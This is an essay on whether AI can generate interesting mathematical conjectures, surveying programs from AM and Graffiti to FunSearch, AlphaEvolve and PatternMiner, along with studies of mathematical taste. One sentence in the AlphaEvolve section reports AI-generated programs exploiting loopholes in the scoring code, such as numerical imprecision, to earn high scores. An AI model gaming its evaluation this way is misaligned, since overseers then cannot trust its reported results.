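# Can AI generate interesting mathematical conjectures and research directions?

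## What makes a conjecture interesting, and programs that used fixed rules to find one

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that mathematicians believe to be true but have not yet proved. They can prove it with a finite chain of steps, each following from axioms, definitions or earlier results, or disprove it with a counterexample. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, as part of a more general claim, that no fifth power is the sum of four fifth powers of positive whole numbers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

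A computer can confirm that equation in a fraction of a second. It can also check proofs written in a language such as Lean, where every definition and step is program code. Mathlib is the main shared library of theorems in Lean. As Yang-Hui He (2026) puts it in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a theorem is correct if the code faithfully expresses the problem and compiles. No similar test exists for whether a theorem was worth proving. A program can print true statements forever (2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 and so on) without producing one that would interest a mathematician. Interestingness, meaning how much a statement, concept or problem deserves mathematicians' attention, is therefore separate from truth. Mathematical taste is the ability to tell in advance which questions, concepts and results will be worth the effort.

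AI's ability to generate interesting conjectures and research directions is easy to misjudge because three different achievements all look like mathematical creativity. One is solving a problem someone else posed, as when the language model GPT-5.4 found a counterexample in May 2026 to a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Another is finding a pattern or an object within an area a person has chosen, such as a new formula for π. The third is choosing the question or the area itself, and with it a research direction, meaning a family of questions or concepts that guides further work. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes setting the agenda, proposing conjectures and solving them. It reports that AI systems now generate many conjectures, most of them trivial, already known or false,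 and that human experts still choose which ones to pursue. That choice matters more as proofs become easier to produce, a condition the mathematician Terence Tao calls proof abundance.

People have been trying to automate the picking of interesting conjectures since the 1970s. Well before anyone trained a program to judge interest from data, programmers wrote their own measures of it into the code. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) names three programs, AM, Graffiti and HR, that scored concepts or conjectures this way.

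### Scoring concepts: AM and HR

Douglas Lenat built AM, the Automated Mathematician, as a doctoral project at Stanford. Lenat (1976) wrote in *AM* that proposing a question that is both interesting and manageable is usually harder than attacking a given problem, and the program was an attempt at the harder task. AM began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as "delete" and "equality", and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It had no information about numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank. AM only filled in slots. This produced new concepts, and the program dropped those with low ratings and gave the best ones their own records.

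The ratings decided what happened next. AM kept an agenda, a list of hundreds or thousands of waiting tasks, and always ran the one with the highest priority. Each task came with one or more reasons, and each reason had a rating R between 0 and 1000. The formula for priority was

priority = √(sum of R²)/1000, capped at 1, × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept).

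For example, the task "check examples of primes" has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. With worths of 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, the second factor is 630, and the priority is 408. Lenat made this formula up as a first guess and found that its exact form hardly mattered. The ratings of the reasons did matter, and each came from a small formula that he had written by hand.

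One heuristic, for instance, proposed weakening any condition that random trials satisfied less than 5 percent of the time, because a looser condition might be more interesting. AM tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality and got two hits, so the heuristic's formula gave this reason for weakening equality a rating of 3 × 242/2 = 363. Weakening equality produced the condition "has the same length as", which is close to the idea of a number. AM later reached multiplication and then its inverse, "divisors of". Another heuristic picked out the elements that a function sends to extreme values, which led AM to the primes, the numbers with the fewest divisors. AM then conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

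AM had rediscovered all of this. Lenat acknowledged that it had found no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own, and he considered most of its less familiar concepts failures. One of these failures tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the result, true or false, into a third.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program to illustrate a habit they saw across AI research of building impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory they embody. Some of the published heuristics depended on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Another heuristic raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so the user's sense of what was promising could influence the run. Much of the discovery might have happened in procedures that Lenat never explained.

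Lenat granted some sloppiness, including that the code often combined several printed rules into one block, so it had about 150 rules instead of 243. His explanation of why AM had worked at all was more revealing. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, and its basic moves edited those programs. Lenat argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that the edits had yielded good mathematics so often only because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. The EURISKO program, AM's successor, was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts, but the same kind of edit applied to a heuristic almost always produced a useless one. Replying to the critics in 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown accepted that any program that wrote enough short pieces of Lisp would write some that an onlooker could read as mathematics. They thought this fact worth studying in itself. But if the good ideas came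 from the choice of language, it is no longer clear how much AM's interest ratings contributed.

Simon Colton's program HR, begun in 1996, made the steps for building concepts explicit. According to *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020), a memoir by one of Colton's supervisors, HR was named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan and shared little with AM beyond its problem. Colton had observed that one can understand a complicated concept by breaking it into small steps. HR did the reverse, building new concepts with "production rules" that slightly change existing ones, according to *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011). *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that generalises HR, illustrates one such rule. Putting "there is a z such that" in front of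 "x times z equals y" gives the concept "x divides y".

HR stored a table of examples for each concept and compared the tables. It conjectured that two concepts were equivalent if their examples were identical, and that a concept had no examples if its table was empty. Separate software then looked for a proof or a counterexample. HR chose which concepts to develop using a weighted sum of simple measures, with weights that the user could set. A concept scored well if it took few steps to construct, if its table was small, or if few other concepts sorted the objects in the same way. A conjectured equivalence scored well if its two sides had been constructed in very different ways.

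HR's best-known find came from number theory, a field that Colton's supervisor had advised avoiding because people had worked on it for thousands of years. HR produced the concept of a number whose count of divisors is itself one of its divisors, which Colton named "refactorable". For example, 9 is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 is one of them. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. The proof is short. The divisor count of an odd refactorable number divides an odd number, so it must be odd. Only squares have an odd number of divisors, because the divisors of any other number n pair off, d with n/d. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined the same numbers in 1990, so HR had found a concept that mathematicians thought worth naming. This is a single case, but it is better evidence for HR's measures than most of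 AM's output is for AM's.

### Comparing bounds: Graffiti and TxGraffiti

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, scored statements only by comparing them with one another. It worked mainly on graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), and on their invariants. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one presents an object. For example, the independence number of a graph is the largest number of vertices one can choose with no two joined by an edge. It is hard to compute for large graphs, so mathematicians look for upper bounds in terms of invariants that are easier to compute.

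A program can generate such bounds endlessly. Fajtlowicz's "Dalmatian" rule, which Craig Larson and Nico Van Cleemput revisited in a 2016 paper, keeps a new bound only if it holds for every graph the program has stored and, for at least one of them, is strictly sharper than every bound already kept. The program then discards any older bound that is no longer strictly the sharpest for any stored graph.

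Suppose the store holds three graphs on four vertices: the complete graph, which joins every pair; the path, which joins the vertices in a line; and the star, which joins one vertex to the other three. A graph's minimum degree is the smallest number of edges meeting at any vertex. Its matching number is the largest number of edges one can choose so that no two share a vertex.

| | Complete graph | Path | Star |
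|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Vertices minus 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vertices minus minimum degree | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Vertices minus matching number | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The program starts with "vertices minus 1". "Vertices minus minimum degree" is true of all three graphs and improves the value for the complete graph from 3 to 1, so it goes in. "Vertices minus matching number" is worse on the complete graph but improves the path from 3 to 2, so it goes in too. "Vertices minus 1" now does no better than a tie, on the star, and the program drops it. (The minimum-degree bound had already made it redundant.)

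Both surviving bounds are true of every graph and easy to prove. A vertex in an independent set has all its neighbours outside the set, and each edge of a matching has at least one end outside the set. Together the two bounds give the exact independence numbers of the stored graphs, 1, 2 and 3, so no true bound can improve on them there and the program stops accepting conjectures. If a person adds a ring of five vertices, whose independence number is 2, both bounds give 3 for it, which leaves room for a better one. Which conjectures count as interesting therefore depends on the graphs and invariants a person has supplied.

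Within those limits, Graffiti did well. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between vertices in a connected graph never exceeds the graph's independence number, and Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. Burtsev and colleagues write that some patterns Graffiti found were later useful in chemistry.

Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, a descendant of Graffiti, starts from a table of graphs and their invariants. It uses linear optimisation to fit the tightest straight-line inequality between two invariants, ranks the inequalities by how many graphs attain equality, and filters them with a version of the Dalmatian rule. One of its conjectures is that if every vertex of a graph has the same nonzero number of edges, then the independence number is at most the matching number. Yair Caro, Davila and Ryan Pepper proved it. The proof takes a few lines from a classical theorem on matchings, but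 nobody seems to have written the statement down before.

### Matching digits: the Ramanujan Machine

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019), a preprint by a team at the Technion in Israel that *Nature* published in revised form in 2021, took its idea of interest from history. Mathematicians have always prized short formulas for famous constants, so the team searched for those. Its main quarry was the continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains a further fraction, and so on without end. An example from the project is

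e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − ...))).

Cutting the right-hand side off after one, two, three, four and five terms gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857, 3.78453 and 3.78443. The left-hand side is 3.78442.

The main algorithm tabulates many simple expressions in the constant, such as e/(e − 2), to a modest number of digits. It then evaluates many continued fractions whose entries follow simple polynomial patterns (here 4, 5, 6, 7 and 1, 2, 3) and looks up each value in the table. With a million candidates on each side, two million evaluations cover a trillion possible equations. At ten digits, one would expect something like a hundred of these to match by accident, so the program recomputes each match to many more digits, where accidental agreement is extremely unlikely. The matches that remain are conjectures with strong numerical support but no proof.

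Were the formulas new, and did anyone need them? The number theorist Frank Calegari attacked the project in a 2019 blog post, arguing that its showpieces were known or followed easily from classical results, and that the publicity had oversold them. On the formula above, the charge of easiness holds up, since first-year calculus proves it. Let Kₘ be the integral of x²(1 − x)ᵐeˣ from 0 to 1. The function x³(1 − x)ᵐ⁺¹eˣ is zero at both ends, so its derivative integrates to zero, and expanding that derivative gives

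(m + 1)Kₘ = (m + 5)Kₘ₊₁ − Kₘ₊₂.

If Tₘ = (m + 1)Kₘ/Kₘ₊₁, the equation becomes Tₘ = (m + 5) − (m + 2)/Tₘ₊₁. Applying it repeatedly gives the continued fraction T₀ = 5 − 2/T₁ = 5 − 2/(6 − 3/T₂), and so on. Since K₀ = e − 2 and K₁ = 3e − 8, the full expression 4 − 1/T₀ equals e/(e − 2). A routine check of convergence completes the proof.

In the *Nature* version, the team acknowledged that several of its conjectures had been simple to prove, but pointed to others, for Catalan's constant and for values of the Riemann zeta function, that were still unproved at the time. It also argued that the method can supply leads where theory is missing, because it needs no theory of the constant. That is a fair defence of the search, but it does not answer Calegari's point that agreement to a hundred digits does not show that a formula is interesting, even though it is evidence that the formula is true.

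The team's later work is a better answer to this criticism. The machine's individual formulas had been minor, but after collecting a large number of them by distributed computing, the team's members noticed patterns and in 2024 described a structure they named the conservative matrix field. It is a grid with a small matrix on each step, chosen so that the product of the matrices between two points is the same along every route. Following the grid to infinity in different directions gives different formulas for related constants, showing that formulas that had looked unconnected are related. In 2025 the team used language models to gather several hundred published formulas for π, and proved that more than nine in ten were connected to others in the collection.

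### The Birch test

According to Yang-Hui He, participants at a 2023 meeting at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge half-jokingly proposed the "Birch test" for judging such programs. They had watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch. In the early 1960s, he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had used a computer to arrive at one of the most famous conjectures in number theory. To pass the test, a discovery must be automatic, with no humans "mucking about in the process"; interpretable, so that one can state it as a conjecture; and non-trivial, hard and interesting enough for the community to work on it. Yang-Hui He's earlier review, *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024), has a stricter version of the second condition, under which a mathematician could not tell the statement from a human colleague's.

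All the programs above produced interpretable statements, although Lenat had to interpret AM's as mathematics. They differ more on non-triviality. AM fails because its good ideas were already known, and HR's conjecture about odd refactorable numbers is too easy. The 2024 review also rejects the Ramanujan Machine's identities, grouping them with results that were either readily proved or not influential enough. That seems fair for the formula for e/(e − 2) but less fair for the identities that resisted proof. Graffiti passes because mathematicians outside the project worked on its conjectures and published the results. The review names a 2022 finding about elliptic curves as the first AI-guided discovery to meet this condition, but if Graffiti counts as AI, it met the condition more than thirty years earlier.

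HR, Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine could all count as automatic if that means only that nobody intervenes while the program runs. The survey *Mathematics* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which no human may choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. None of these programs comes close to meeting it, since Fajtlowicz picked the invariants and the Technion team picked the constants. It is hard to see how any program could meet it fully, because somebody has to write the first algorithm. The useful part of the strict definition is the requirement that the machine choose where to look.

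By November 2026, in He's judgment, no major conjecture from an AI had passed all three conditions. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, argues that one system does satisfy them, in a version where the discovery must be important enough "to spark new research". The system, HypothesiX, combines the language model GPT-5 with a reasoning layer. Das asked it for a simple but non-trivial inequality between the count of primes and the count of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, so the subject came from the prompt. HypothesiX produced a new function, B, that depends on a limit x and on a number Q, which must be a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. The primes up to x are sorted and counted by their remainder on division by Q. B is the sum of the smaller of the two counts for every two remainders r and r + 2 that share no factor with Q. The leading conjecture is that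 the number of twin-prime pairs up to x is never more than B + 2, for any x from 7 upwards and any permitted Q. Das checked it numerically for Q = 30 and Q = 210 and wrote that current methods cannot prove it. The conjecture is false, and Q = 2310 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11) with x = 13 is a counterexample. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13, and the remainders 2 away from it, 11 and 15, both share a factor with Q. B is therefore 0 and the conjectured maximum is two pairs, but there are three (3 and 5, 5 and 7, 11 and 13).

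## Case reports: what learning systems have found, and who chose the question

AM, HR and Graffiti produced statements in bulk, so each needed a rule for choosing among them. Learning systems were first used more narrowly in research mathematics. People picked the topic, and a system trained on examples helped them find a pattern or an object within it. People have since left much more of the choosing to the machine in some cases than in others.

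### Knots and Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early case, a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the mathematicians Marc Lackenby, András Juhász and Geordie Williamson. Their method is a loop that starts when a mathematician guesses that two quantities attached to the same objects are related. The team computes both quantities for many objects and trains a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to predict one from the other. If the predictions beat chance on objects left out of training, the quantities are probably related. Attribution techniques then measure how strongly the prediction responds to each input. The mathematician uses these measurements to state a conjecture, looks for counterexamples, and revises the statement or tries to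 prove it.

Lackenby and Juhász applied this to knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. One invariant of a knot, its signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as volume, come from the natural "hyperbolic" geometry of the space around most knots. According to DeepMind (2021), no existing theory had suggested that the signature was directly related to this geometry.

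The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, set out the project step by step. The mathematicians selected about twelve geometric invariants, and the team computed them, along with the signature, for 2.7 million knots. The network predicted the signature correctly 78 percent of the time. Attribution showed that three numbers did nearly all the work. They describe the surface of a tube around the knot. A meridian is a loop once around the tube, a longitude is a loop along its length, and the geometry gives each a size and direction, which one can write as complex numbers μ and λ. Since λ is real by convention, that makes three real numbers in all. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

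slope(K) = Re(λ/μ), the real part of λ divided by μ.

If you leave the meridian at a right angle and go straight along the surface until you meet the meridian again, you have traveled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number, which need not be whole, is the slope.

A plot showed that the signature is roughly half the slope, and the slope alone gave the same 78 percent accuracy as all twelve invariants. The mathematicians first conjectured that |2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂, with two constants c₁ and c₂. They then suspected that one special class of knots might break this, generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples. The revised statement, which they proved, is

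|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

Here K is any knot with a hyperbolic geometry, σ(K) is its signature, vol(K) is the volume of the space around it, and c is a constant that works for every such knot. The injectivity radius inj(K) is the largest radius at which a ball fits around every point of that space, away from the knot, without overlapping itself. When this radius is very small, the right-hand side is very large, so the inequality only weakly constrains how slope and signature are related.

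People therefore chose the area, phrased both inequalities and found the flaw in the first one. They were also the first to judge how interesting the connection was. The team called it "simple yet profound" in a passage quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind’s AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021).

Williamson's problem concerned permutations, the ways of ordering the numbers from 1 to n. Swapping two numbers that stand in increasing order is a step up, and one permutation lies below another if a series of such steps leads from it to the other. Two permutations and everything between them form a Bruhat interval, which one can draw as a graph with an edge for each swap. The two permutations at the ends of an interval also have a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, an important object in representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. For 1234 and 3412, for instance,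 the polynomial is 1 + q. The usual ways of computing it use the permutations. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that two intervals have the same polynomial if their graphs have the same shape, whatever permutations label them.

The graphs are hard to think about because some had 362,880 vertices, while the polynomials had degree four at most. The team trained a network on 24,000 examples, and it predicted the four coefficients with accuracies between 63 and 98 percent, which suggested that the graphs contain the information needed to find the polynomials. Using a smaller input graph, inspired by earlier work, raised the accuracies to between 95.6 and 99 percent. To the team's surprise, attribution then picked out the edges for "extremal reflections", which are swaps that involve the first or last of the n numbers.

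The hint led to the hypercube decomposition, which splits an interval into a part shaped like an interval for n − 1 numbers and a part where extremal edges form hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the square and the cube. In *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) proved a formula for the polynomial that uses one particular decomposition, but finding that decomposition requires the labels. They conjectured that the formula works with any hypercube decomposition, and tests on about three million intervals found no exception. If the conjecture is true, combinatorial invariance follows, because the shape alone is enough to find a decomposition.

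Other specialists used hypercube decompositions to give a new proof of invariance for intervals that start at the unshuffled order, and *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) extended the theory further. This is good evidence of interest, though the work fails the Birch test's automation requirement.

OpenAI then proved the conjecture itself, in a manuscript dated 24 September 2026 and released on 6 October. Caselli and Marietti had nearly finished *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026), for which the conjecture was the main motivation, and they maintained that their approach was still of interest. A stronger conjecture, about smaller pieces of intervals known as flipclasses, remains open. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, strengthened it further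 and proved a first case. They credit two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with both the statement and the proof of one theorem. The models therefore formulated a new result within a research direction that people had set.

Assessments of how much the networks of 2021 contributed have differed. Williamson told *New Scientist* that year that he had spent about a year feeling that the computers knew something he did not. But in a 2023 essay, *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, he described the effect of deep learning on pure mathematics so far as modest. Davis thought "guiding intuition" was the wrong description, because he took intuition to be a sense of why something is so, and the networks had only marked features as important or unimportant. He added that ordinary statistics would probably have found the knot result, since it involved twelve inputs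 and a nearly linear relation.

Davis seems right about the knots. The Kazhdan–Lusztig case is harder to dismiss, as he acknowledged, because the input was enormous and the attribution pointed to something the team had not thought to examine. But in both projects the network measured only how well one quantity predicts another. The mathematicians made the questions interesting by choosing pairs of quantities that nobody knew how to connect.

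### An agent that runs the loop itself

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) hands most of this loop to an agent, a large language model (LLM) that runs software and acts on the results. A person supplies a broad objective, a budget and some suggested reading. The agent chooses a prediction task, generates data, trains a small model, examines it and writes a conjecture. It then searches for counterexamples, which go into the next round of training, and it may attempt a proof at any point. It also compares each conjecture with the literature and assesses whether settling it would clarify or rule out anything in an active area. The agent has to argue in words that a conjecture is interesting, whereas AM scored interest numerically.

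Zeng and colleagues tried the system on five problems from a survey that the combinatorialist Richard Stanley published in 2000. They chose the survey partly because mathematicians already consider its problems highly interesting. The problems concern quantities that mathematicians know or suspect are never negative, and most involve finding what those quantities count. (The coefficient of xᵏ in (x + 1)ⁿ, for example, counts the ways to choose k things from n.) The team reported new results on four of the five.

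| Stanley's problem | New | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | A limit on "projection tests"; an inequality that proves two published conjectures | Two classical conditions under which the constant is zero |
| Kronecker coefficients | None | Classical inequalities, and an upper bound of 2 in a special case |
| Row sums of character tables | A formula and an algorithm for certain families | Positive formulas for one simple family |
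| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | Restrictions on any failure of invariance at length 13 | Invariance up to length 12 |
| Monomial immanants | Non-negativity for a wider family of coefficients | None |

The rediscoveries are some evidence that the conjectures are interesting, as HR's refactorable numbers were, because mathematicians had found these statements worth publishing. The Kazhdan–Lusztig row shows how quickly a conjecture can become less interesting. The agent had conjectured a bound on certain coefficients that would have established invariance at length 13, but nobody needed the bound for that purpose once OpenAI had proved invariance at every length.

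The result on projection tests depended on a human decision. Schubert structure constants count nested sequences of spaces (a point on a line in a plane, and so on) that meet given conditions. A projection test keeps only some of the dimensions in the sequence and checks whether the weakened conditions have a common solution. If they have none, the constant is zero. The agent looked for zeros that the test misses unless it keeps many dimensions. It sought examples that needed five dimensions, then six, then seven, until the team saw that the examples should become one theorem and told it to look for a general construction. The agent itself found the pattern and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero.

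The agent did change direction, however. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the moves in the research logs, and the most common was switching to a different question, with 17 instances. In the Kronecker study, the agent first asked when a coefficient is zero, then when it is small, and then how coefficients compare with one another. These changes produced no new theorem in that study.

There is only weak evidence that the loop itself was more useful than a language model alone. Two versions of GPT-6.2 made one 15-minute attempt at each problem without the loop and mostly found formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to reach more general statements. The team suggests that constant feedback from experiments may improve "research taste", but PatternMiner also had human help and 61 sessions on the Schubert problem alone. In a narrower test with better controls, two agents saw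 the same predictions from a trained network and each wrote a mathematical rule for making them. The agent that also saw how the network's internal parts affected its predictions got 214 of 249 unseen pairs right, against 174 for the other. But each condition had only one session, and the test measured how accurate the rules were, not how interesting they were.

### Searching for objects

Another group of systems looks for constructions, which are explicit objects, such as graphs or sets of points, that prove a bound or refute a conjecture. Each system generates candidates, scores them with a program written by people, and uses the best ones to guide the next batch.

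In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to search for counterexamples to published conjectures. One conjecture was that in any connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices, the matching number plus the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which vertices are joined is at least √(n − 1) + 1. Wagner's network built graphs one edge at a time, and training made the choices behind the best-scoring graphs more likely. It found a counterexample with 19 vertices. One such graph has two hubs with eight leaves each, plus one vertex joined to both hubs. Every edge touches a hub, so the matching number is 2, and the largest eigenvalue is √10. Their sum is about 5.16, below the conjectured minimum of about 5.24.

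In 2024, Wagner, François Charton, Jordan Ellenberg and Williamson built PatternBoost, which alternates between improving candidates by small changes and training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate the best ones. They used it to refute a 30-year-old conjecture about how many edges one can remove from a hypercube without increasing the greatest distance between two corners.

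DeepMind's FunSearch searches for programs that build mathematical objects. Its best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the previous best was 496. The points in dimension 8 are lists of eight entries, each 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. An LLM rewrites a short function that ranks all 6,561 points. A fixed program goes through them in that order, adding each point that completes no line, and the function's score is the size of the final set. The highest-scoring functions go into the next prompt. Because the output was readable code, the team could study how it worked. In a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the highest-scoring program, restricted the search to objects with that symmetry, and got a better result.

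AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites larger programs. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Wagner reported testing it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several. The team had to guard against programs that earned high scores by exploiting loopholes in the scoring code, such as numerical imprecision.

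These are discoveries in the ordinary sense, since nobody had found a cap set of size 512 before. But a set of 512 points is interesting because mathematicians already wanted large cap sets. The score encodes that judgment, and the search cannot revise it. The search would run the same way if the score measured something pointless. The closest these cases came to producing a new question was when people noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's code.

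### Problems that people had posed

Paul Erdős left thousands of problems, many with a cash prize that served as a rough measure of interest. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he offered $10 or $25 for some and thousands for those he thought important or difficult. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website, where he also worked out the most sensible reading of the ambiguous ones. AI companies soon found they could use the list as a benchmark.

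The first big announcement came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who had marked the problems "open" only because he did not know of a solution, replied that the model had found solutions in the existing literature. Weil deleted the post after what eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes as a backlash. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is not solving open problems. That Christmas, two amateurs made the same mistake when they used GPT-5.2 to "solve" Problem 333 and then learned that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977.

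New solutions came within days. On 4 January 2026 the same pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, on divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier proof. That month a team led by Google DeepMind worked through 700 problems, solving four and finding old solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems. An OpenAI model then produced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture on distances between points, and nine mathematicians assessed it in a companion paper. The model's answer opened up a research direction that people recognised and followed. Within weeks, as Quanta Magazine reports, Bloom and three others had used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous conjecture, on sums and products.

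On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics, well beyond the Erdős problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By their count, of the 372, it fully solved 63 percent (roughly 6 percent of all the problems it attempted) and solved special cases of another 27 percent. It settled 78 of the 372 with counterexamples. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so people did little to steer the model after giving it a problem.

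The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) imagined G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan about his identities. But Ramanujan came up with the identities himself, whereas OpenAI's model answered questions that mathematicians had already asked. The 372 problems are the ones the model could make progress on, not necessarily the ones it would have picked as most worthwhile.

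The proofs may still involve some taste, because a long argument requires choosing which intermediate statements to aim for. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and it introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Four other papers in the release cite the paper. These citations suggest the result is fruitful, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for most of the others an outsider cannot tell how much of the approach came from the prompt. A more direct test of taste would be to have a model rank the 4,000 problems by importance before trying any, and then see which answers mathematicians went on to use.

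## Tests of whether models can judge interest and pose good problems

Most benchmarks for mathematical AI don't test taste, because answers are much easier to mark than questions. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for AI, describe research as finding a big question, breaking it into smaller ones and proving the answers. They explain in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that they tested only the proving because it is the easiest part to measure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also measures only solving, since people chose its 68 open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty.

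Since late 2025, a few studies have tried to test the harder skills of judging interest and posing good problems. Some compare a model's judgments of interest with people's. Others have a model produce concepts, conjectures or problems, and then try to evaluate the results.

### Rating competition problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person thought about each of ten problems for at least a minute and rated it from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The full set of 18 problems included eight from American school competitions, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems many times.

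The team averaged the ratings of each problem and compared models with people using R², the squared correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of averages lie exactly on a line and 0 if they have no linear relation. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When the team split the people at random into two groups, R² between the groups' averages was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This comparison is rough because there were only 18 problems (the 95 percent interval for the human figure is 0.53 to 0.87), and including a problem as dull as 28 + 13 makes agreement easier.

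Averages also hide disagreement. If half the participants rate a problem 30 and the other half rate it 90, a model that always answers 60 matches the average but none of the participants. The team therefore calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to reproduce the human ones. In this example it is 30 points. Two random groups of participants were 9.5 points apart, while GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the participants and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. The closest single model was the small Mistral 7B, at 12.4, but much of the variety in its ratings seems to have been random. When the team reduced the randomness in its sampling, the distance rose to 19.0. Pooling the ratings of four models gave a distance of 9.1.

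To study reasons, the team surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The competitors used four grades to rate how much each of 11 factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, generally matters to them. For every factor, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". The team asked each model the same questions 50 times, and most models used only one or two of the grades for any given factor.

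The models' ratings of interest also closely followed their ratings of difficulty. R² between the two was 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for o3, but averaged 0.47 within individual people on Prolific. Some of that gap may be noise, since each person rated so few problems. The result suggests how a model can broadly agree with people even if it judges interest differently. If people prefer the harder problems in a set, a model that rates interest mostly by difficulty will give ratings similar to theirs.

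### Picking out theorems in Mathlib

Competition problems are a narrow sample, and none of these raters were chosen for being research mathematicians. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff used choices that mathematicians had already made in their work. Mathlib contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Its contributors mark 3,205 of them as main results in a file's documentation, link others from curated lists such as "100 theorems", and refer to 1,684 by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

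Gangloff measured features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. These include the lengths of the statement and the proof, the number of layers of earlier results the theorem builds on, and the mix of subfields the proof draws on. A statistical model learned how much weight to give each feature. For comparison, Gangloff gave the language model Qwen2.5-32B only the statement, without the theorem's name, and had it rate how interesting it was from 0 to 9.

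The score for both is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen theorem that mathematicians singled out above a randomly chosen one from the same subfield that they did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
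| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features known once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

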